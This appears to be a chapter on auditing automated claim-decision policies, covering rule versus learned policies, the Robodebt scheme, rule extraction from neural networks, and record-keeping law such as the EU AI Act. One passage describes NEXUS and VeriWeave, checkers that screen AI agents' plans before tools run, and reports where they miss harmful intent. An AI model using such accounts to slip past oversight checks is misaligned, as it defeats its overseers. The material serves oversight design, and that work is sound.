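Someone outside the insurer might ask why the desk sent a £2,300 claim to a person. If the incumbent made the decision, the answer is that the claim was above £2,000, which anyone can check against the rule in seconds. If the candidate made the decision, an employee can look up the complete record, but the candidate computed the decision from that record using a very large number of learned weights.

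A hand-written rule is also easier to change safely. If the manager raises the £200 threshold to £250, only claims between those amounts can get a different decision. Retraining the candidate on a few new receipts could change its decision on any claim.

One argument for learned policies is that they can use everything known about a claim, while the incumbent rule looks only at the amount. A learned policy can also give graded probabilities, so the desk can send the closest calls to people. Unlike a fixed threshold, those probabilities leave records that the desk can use to evaluate other policies.

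An auditor can also test a policy without reading it. The insurer can run the candidate on a million old claims, run it again with only the postcode changed in each, and count how many decisions change. The desk can test a hand-written rule the same way, because it is also a program. Both kinds of policy therefore have this advantage over human judgement, since no team of employees could decide a million claims twice.

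Learned policies don't always perform better than hand-written ones, either. In the driving tests described earlier, a simple rule more than twenty years old beat a learned planner in interactive simulation, so the insurer has to measure the difference in performance on its own claims.

### Proving what a set of rules can't do

People can sometimes prove that written rules will never allow a particular action. Amazon designed the Cedar language for this. Its access rules state who may do what with which files or tools. Each rule permits or forbids certain requests, and a request succeeds only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Cedar leaves out loops and other features that would make the rules hard to analyse, so a program can translate the rules into a logical formula and search for a request that satisfies it.

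Suppose the desk writes two rules for its payment tool:

- permit a payment if the claim is under £200;
- permit a payment if the receipt matches the claim.

The manager believes that no payment above £2,000 can go out without a person's approval. To check this, the program looks for a request that satisfies:

(amount < 200 or receipt matches) and amount > 2,000 and not approved

It finds one, a £2,500 claim with a matching receipt. Each rule looks sensible alone, but together they allow a payment that should need approval. If the manager adds a rule that forbids unapproved payments above £2,000, no request can satisfy the formula. This result covers every possible claim, including ones nobody has made yet, which no set of test cases could do.

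Such tools matter more as rule sets grow. Thirty rules form 435 pairs, too many to check by eye after every edit. *VeriWeave Govern* reduces the problem by always giving prohibitions priority. It proves that once a prohibition applies to a request, adding permissive rules can't weaken it, regardless of the rules' order.

A proof covers only what the formula mentions. If a faulty form marks every claim as approved, the payment tool will follow its rules and send the money. CrowdStrike's 21-field rule and Knight Capital's flag were also simple to read, but both caused damage because of how other code handled them. A clear rule's effect can depend on outside data, such as the exchange rate that changed the desk's treatment of a €232 claim.

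### Robodebt

A rule can also be simple, do what its designers intended, and still be wrong. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method:

1. Take a person's income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the year's fortnights.
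3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that they didn't under-report.
5. If they don't show it, demand repayment.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work and receives benefits for the other 13. The student correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaged over the whole year, the earnings are A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation produces A$1,000 of apparently unreported income in each fortnight on benefits. The department then demands money the student doesn't owe.

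The method assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme, reports in Austaxpolicy that this was rarely true. Among people on benefits who had earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% on the main unemployment payment and 5% to 10% on parenting payments. Over 80% of people with variable incomes had periods when their income was more than A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

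The method was also unlawful, because the law set benefits according to what people actually earned in each fortnight. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Commission's overview, the scheme went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, and by late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

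#### Who read the rule?

Government lawyers and a policy adviser found the fault by reading the proposal in late 2014, before the scheme began. The lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and the adviser pointed out that the resulting debts could be wrong. But the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal.

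The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so the people who received them couldn't read the rule.

An official reviewer examined the scheme but didn't stop it. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. That qualification obscures the problem, because an annual total can't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Glenn recognised that averaging overstated some debts and recommended a full evaluation before any further, gradual expansion. The Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

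#### Which of the six properties would have exposed it?

Versioning and reproducibility would not have exposed the fault, because an exact rerun would have produced the same false debt. They would have helped later to identify which debts relied on averaging.

Replay could have exposed it before the first letter went out, if the department had used cases with known answers. Its officers had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year by hand, and they asked employers for detailed pay records when they couldn't otherwise explain a discrepancy. The department could have applied averaging to the files with those records and compared the results. Officers chose the files most likely to involve an overpayment, so the sample wasn't typical, but false debts would probably have been easy to find even there.

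A shadow evaluation could have done the same for new cases. The system would have calculated debts without sending demands, while officers obtained payslips for a random sample. Without the payslips, the evaluation would have shown only how many debts the system would raise.

Robodebt had a staged rollout but no effective test between stages. The department ran pilots and a manual version in 2015, then the trial with about 1,000 people. The Royal Commission found that nobody had properly evaluated the pilots or the manual version before the full launch. The pilots had shown that only about 40% of people got in touch, so the system would use averages for most of the others.

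Reversibility allowed the government to return the money, but it couldn't remove the distress that the demands had caused.

More evidence might not have changed the outcome, because officials already had the lawyers' warning. The Commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), names four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman's office, that failed to hinder the scheme. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked departments to open their automated rules to independent experts and document the basis for the assumptions behind such measures. If someone had written "we assume equal earnings in every fortnight" beside the formula, an expert could have checked it against existing data in an afternoon.

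### Turning a learned policy into rules

Researchers have tried to combine the performance of a learned policy with the readability of rules by extracting the rules from the policy. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best-known early method. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to imitate a neural network:

1. Run the network and record what it does in each situation.
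2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree, and ask the network what it would have done in the situations the tree reaches.
4. Add the answers to the examples and fit a new tree, then repeat.

Step 3 matters because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in situations the network never reached, like the driving models that couldn't recover from their own errors. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would be expensive. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) states the weight of a situation s as:

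ℓ(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected result if the network makes the decision, and Q(s, a) is the expected result after action a. The weight is therefore the expected loss from choosing the worst action instead of the network's choice. If the network's choice on a large claim would cost the desk £5 and the worst choice would cost £1,905, the claim has a weight of 1,900. A small claim on which the two choices would cost £5 and £45 has a weight of 40. The tree will therefore use more of its questions on the large claim.

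Bastani and colleagues proved properties of some of these trees. But *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that VIPER works poorly on tasks with many inputs. Trees can also become too large for anyone to understand as a whole. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used trees with about 1,800 questions for each agent, or 4,200 when it allowed longer chains of questions. A computer can still check a tree of that size, and a person can follow one decision through it.

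A rule set extracted from a learned policy may also describe that policy badly. People usually measure its fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the policy choose the same action. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple model that matched a game-playing network 82.9% of the time played poorly, while a decision tree that matched another network only 54.7% of the time played better than that network.

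That tree could be a good replacement for the network, but it would explain the network poorly. If the insurer deploys an extracted tree, an auditor can examine the rules that decide claims. If the insurer keeps the network and shows the auditor a tree with 95% fidelity, the tree's action will differ from the network's on about one claim in twenty, and those may be the claims people dispute.

### When similar rules hide different behaviour

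In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tested whether extracted rules show that two agents behave alike. Liu trained eight agents on each of two small control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm upwards.

Liu divided each measurement, such as the pole's angle, into four ranges. CartPole has four measurements, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible conditions. A program then read each agent's training log. It wrote a rule for a condition if the agent had taken the same action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of occasions. To compare two agents, Liu divided the number of rules they shared by the number of different rules they had between them:

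overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap averaged 0.56 across the 28 pairs of CartPole agents. Liu then studied the behaviour of one pair, whose overlap was 0.58. The two agents' rules had 77 conditions in common and gave the same action for every one. But on 10,000 fresh states, the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which is about chance with two possible actions.

The reason may be that the agents reached different states. Each agent's runs supplied half of the 10,000 states. On the first agent's states, the second agent always pushed the cart the same way, while the first pushed left and right about equally often. On the second agent's states, the first agent pushed the other way all but six times in 5,000. The four ranges may also be too coarse, since one rule can cover states that need different actions. The rules also summarised training, when the agents were still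 changing.

Liu measured six kinds of auditability separately, which are different from the six engineering properties of a decision policy:

| What Liu tested | Result in CartPole |
|---|---|
| Trace integrity: does the log match what happened? | Every step that Liu replayed matched exactly |
| Lossless coding: can a program restore the log from a compressed copy? | Yes, exactly |
| Rule coverage: how often does a rule apply? | On 98.3% of the combined policy's decisions |
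| Behavioural agreement: do two agents act alike? | On 51.4% of fresh states |
| Composition quality: how well do the agents' combined rules perform? | 206 points out of 500, although four of the eight agents scored 500 alone |
| Value-model reliability: can estimates of each action's value guide a policy? | No; the resulting policy scored 9 out of 500 |

A perfect log can accompany rules that don't predict behaviour, which an average of these results would hide. The combined rules also performed far worse than the best networks, which supports the argument that making rules readable can reduce performance.

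The evidence comes from only two small tasks, with eight training runs for each. The 51.4% figure comes from a single pair of agents on one task, so it shows that agents with similar rules can behave very differently, but not how often they do. The Acrobot agents couldn't help answer that question because their rules overlapped by only 0.096 on average.

### Written limits around a learned policy

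An organisation can also use written rules for hard limits and a learned model for the choices that remain. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a program that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. Nine written rules look for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspending, and a separate scan looks for passwords and other sensitive values. A learned model then estimates the plan's risk from nine features, including its length and whether it deletes anything. The program combines them as follows:

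- Two or more critical violations always block the plan.
- One critical violation blocks it if the risk score is at least 0.75. Otherwise, the program asks the user to confirm.
- Less serious violations lead to a confirmation or a request to revise the plan.
- If no rule objects, a risk score of at least 0.70 still leads to a confirmation.

The learned score can change a block into a request for human review, but it can't approve a plan with a critical violation. A learned model can also be small enough to inspect, as this one is, with only one weight for each feature.

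On 128 synthetic cases, the rules and the model together chose the right response 64.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the rules alone. Adding the model did not improve detection of unsafe plans. The F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.949 either way. On AgentHarm, a test in which harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools, both versions scored only 0.591, and neither the rules nor the model could detect the difference in intent.

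*VeriWeave Govern* gives the learned part a smaller role. The model scores whether a document, such as a change approval, is acceptable as evidence. Written rules then decide whether to deny the action, send it to a person or allow it. If a required document is missing, the action goes to a person, however many other documents the agent supplies. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the system was right 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped.

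In a more realistic test, two people judged 150 cases drawn from EU and Austrian regulations and agreed on all of them. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched their decisions more closely than the rule-based systems did, because those systems were more conservative. At the claims desk, such caution would leave more claims waiting for staff.

Hard limits can also distort a policy that is still learning. When Liu forced the CartPole agents to follow their own extracted rules during training, their average score fell from 327 to 272. The program kept updating the rules from new logs but never withdrew one, because the agents could no longer try the actions that might have contradicted it. An insurer that sets hard limits on a learning policy therefore needs the same random checks as an insurer that uses a fixed threshold.

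### What each property needs

A short written rule makes decisions much easier to explain, but people reading the rule may not notice a false assumption in it. Testing the rule against independent facts takes much the same work as testing a learned policy. Learned policies take more work to audit mostly because they have more parts and their errors are less predictable.

| Property | What a hand-written rule needs | What a learned policy needs |
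|---|---|---|
| Versioning | The rule's text, its lookup tables and the program that runs it | All of these, plus the weights, prompts and settings; for a hosted model, the full answers as well |
| Reproducibility | Stored inputs, including times and exchange rates, and a fixed order for cases that affect each other | The same, plus stored random draws and either stored model answers or software that repeats its calculations exactly |
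| Replay | Old cases whose right answers people established independently | The same cases, plus repeated runs to separate a fault from chance |
| Shadow evaluation | A random sample of decisions for people to check, including ones that look routine | The same sample, plus a check that live data has the same format as the training data |
| Staged rollout | Early cases that use every condition in the rule, and a test that can stop the next stage | Enough checked cases to reveal occasional errors, and at least one measure that gets worse when the policy merely pleases people |
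| Reversibility | The old rule and tables, a plan for open cases, and a way to compensate people | The same, plus the old weights or continued access to the hosted model, and corrected records before anyone retrains it |

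## What records and change controls does the law already require?

Some industries have no choice about keeping records or controlling changes. These are four of the most detailed sets of rules:

| Rules | Who must follow them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Companies that supply such systems ("providers") and organisations that use them ("deployers") | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
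| US medical device law, section 515C | Device makers that choose to have future changes approved in advance | In force since December 2022 |
| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | In force since January 2018 |
| US guidance on model risk | Nobody, but regulators wrote it mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets | Current version issued in April 2026 |

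None of these laws would apply to the invented claims desk. The AI Act comes closest, because its high-risk uses include some insurance. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, from Legal 500 (2026), lists recruitment, credit checks, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among those uses. Paying claims for phones and boilers isn't one of them.

### When do the AI Act's duties start?

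The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and guidance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The amendment didn't reword the logging and oversight duties.

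Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. This gives companies a reason to deploy a system before the deadline and then avoid improving it. A company that relies on the exemption also needs good version records to show that the design has stayed the same.

The Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) point out. Such a system must infer from its input how to produce an output, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The incumbent would therefore fall outside the Act, and Robodebt's averaging formula probably would too, even though reclaiming welfare benefits is on the high-risk list.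 Some systems built on written rules may still count, since the 2026 amendment includes expert systems among the types of AI that official assessors may examine.

### Logs and human oversight

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The AI Act doesn't specify what data other systems must record, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes. That guide connects data versioning and the tracking of training runs to Article 12, but the article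 mentions neither.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers the same duty. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records required by financial law. Six months would often be too short for the claims desk, where a fraud investigation may begin after the logs have been deleted.

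The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. If a health insurer's system quotes 500 prices that are too high, an employee must be able to correct them, but Article 14 doesn't require a way to find and refund customers who have already paid.

Putting a person in charge may also achieve little. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a warning in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. According to another IAPP article, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to intervene,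 and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong. The second article is a practitioner's impression, and nobody can measure compliance with these duties until they apply.

#### The unfinished logging standard

A technical standard could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. A draft from CEN, the European standards body, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. CEN plans to publish the standard, *prEN 18229-1*, on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties start. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which ISO listed as "under publication" in June 2026. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one connects that basis to the Act, so that companies that follow the European standard can be presumed to comply.

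The draft would lengthen log retention for systems that could cause irreversible harm. Their providers would have to ensure that logs last until people can identify the harm and trace its source. But the draft defines traceability narrowly. The logs must contain enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs could meet this requirement without showing why the system treated a particular person as it did.

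#### Which changes need a new assessment?

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a later change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It exempts changes that result from the system continuing to learn, if the provider set them out in advance and the original assessment covered them.

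A health insurer that retrains its pricing model every month wouldn't need a new assessment for each routine update if the original one covered monthly retraining and set limits on the results. Using the same model to decide claims would change its purpose. Replacing the hosted language model that reads applications is a harder case, and the Commission was still writing guidelines on such questions in June 2026. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, so it is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

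### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains a model twice a year could therefore have to apply twice a year. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan instead. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

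The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- **A description of the modifications** states exactly what the maker intends to change.
- **A modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

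The Toronto model predicts which infants will need kidney surgery. Its maker might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals and release a new version only if its AUROC on unseen patients is at least 0.90 (an illustrative figure). The plan couldn't cover a version designed to detect tumours, because that version would have a different purpose.

Of the four regimes, this comes closest to requiring a promotion rule fixed in advance. But the FDA approves the procedure without seeing the models it will produce, so poorly chosen test data could let several bad updates through. For example, an update could meet the 0.90 threshold on stored JPEGs and still fail on a hospital's PNGs unless the plan includes a test on live data, such as a silent trial. The plan also governs versions rather than individual decisions, so it doesn't require a hospital to store the input the model used to assess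 a particular child.

### Limits on trading algorithms

Delegated Regulation 2017/589 treats hand-written and learned policies alike. Under EU law, algorithmic trading means that a computer program decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. A three-line rule counts as much as a neural network. An investment firm that trades this way must do the following:

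- **Before deployment or a substantial update**, test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and get authorisation from a person whom senior management has designated.
- **Before deployment**, set limits on the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of the positions, and the number of trading venues.
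- **While trading**, monitor the orders in real time and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at every venue at once. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".
- **After each material change to the software**, keep a record of when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A separate EU regulation requires the firm to keep data on orders and transactions for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

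These duties address much of what went wrong at Knight Capital, an American firm that failed before the regulation existed. A tested limit on positions could have stopped its router early. Cancelling every open order would also have helped, but wouldn't have undone trades already made.

A legal duty to have limits doesn't guarantee that they work. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of the order, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators, who enforce similar rules, fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. They found that it had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a warning without reading all of it. This single case doesn't show how common such failures are.

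### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced the guidance on model risk management that banks had used since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including one from 1997 on credit scoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes, monitor it, document it and keep an inventory of models. It also recommends that independent experts examine each model critically and have enough standing to get it changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

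Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow these recommendations, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

The guidance also doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, or deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the claims desk belonged to a bank, the guidance would cover the candidate's fraud-scoring model, but not the language model that reads each claim or any part of the hand-written incumbent. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for these tools, but don't specify which. The guidance recommends that banks validate and monitor models from outside suppliers even when they can't see the code or data.

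### Objections about cost and personal data

Critics of the AI Act, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argue that it demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the recent changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly gave more time to comply. According to the amending regulation, the burden has been heavier than expected because standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation also lets smaller companies submit simpler technical documents.

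Storage is unlikely to be the main cost. At Chawla and Koul's maximum of 1.44 kilobytes per call, a desk handling 50,000 claims a year, with ten calls per claim, would store 720 megabytes a year. Even at 100 times that size, the year's records would fit on a laptop. Staff time probably costs far more, because staff have to decide which events matter, test the system, write the documents and repeat some of this after a substantial modification, though a finished standard would reduce the guesswork.

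A more serious objection is that the records may contain personal data, which EU data protection law requires organisations to keep no longer than necessary. An investigator, however, may want every detail of a case years later. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for planning retention. That minimum justifies keeping the required logs for six months, but not keeping everything in them indefinitely. The company could keep the version and the action for years and delete a customer's medical history sooner, using the redaction and encryption methods described earlier, but it could then no longer rerun the decision.

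### Which of the six properties are compulsory?

| Property | EU AI Act, once the duties apply | FDA change control plan | EU trading rules | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Required in the technical documents; only implied for each logged decision | Implied, because the maker must show that each change fits the plan | Required, as a record of each material change | Implied by the model inventory |
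| Reproducibility | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Replay | Not required | Tests on data, but no reruns of disputed cases | Tests before use, but no reruns of disputed cases | Tests on past data recommended |
| Shadow evaluation | Not required | Optional part of the plan | Not required | Not required |
| Staged rollout | Not required | Optional part of the plan | Partly required, through limits set before deployment | Limits suggested if validation is late |
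| Reversibility | Required for outputs, along with a way to stop the system | Optional part of the plan | Required for orders that haven't been executed | Not required |

The rules focus on controlling a system as a whole, so a firm could follow any of them and still be unable to explain an individual decision. Suppose that in 2028 a health insurer's system raises a customer's price by £300. The log contains the time, the version, the new price and the name of the employee in charge. This might satisfy the draft standard, because an authority can check that the approved version was running and setting prices. But the insurer didn't store the customer's data as they stood that day, and the hosted model has since been retired, so nobody can rerun the decision or find out which fact raised the price.

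Other laws may still require an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made entirely by machine, whether the rule is learned or hand-written. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court said a complex formula alone wouldn't be enough. The health insurer could describe how its system generally sets prices, but without the missing data it couldn't reliably explain how it had set this one.
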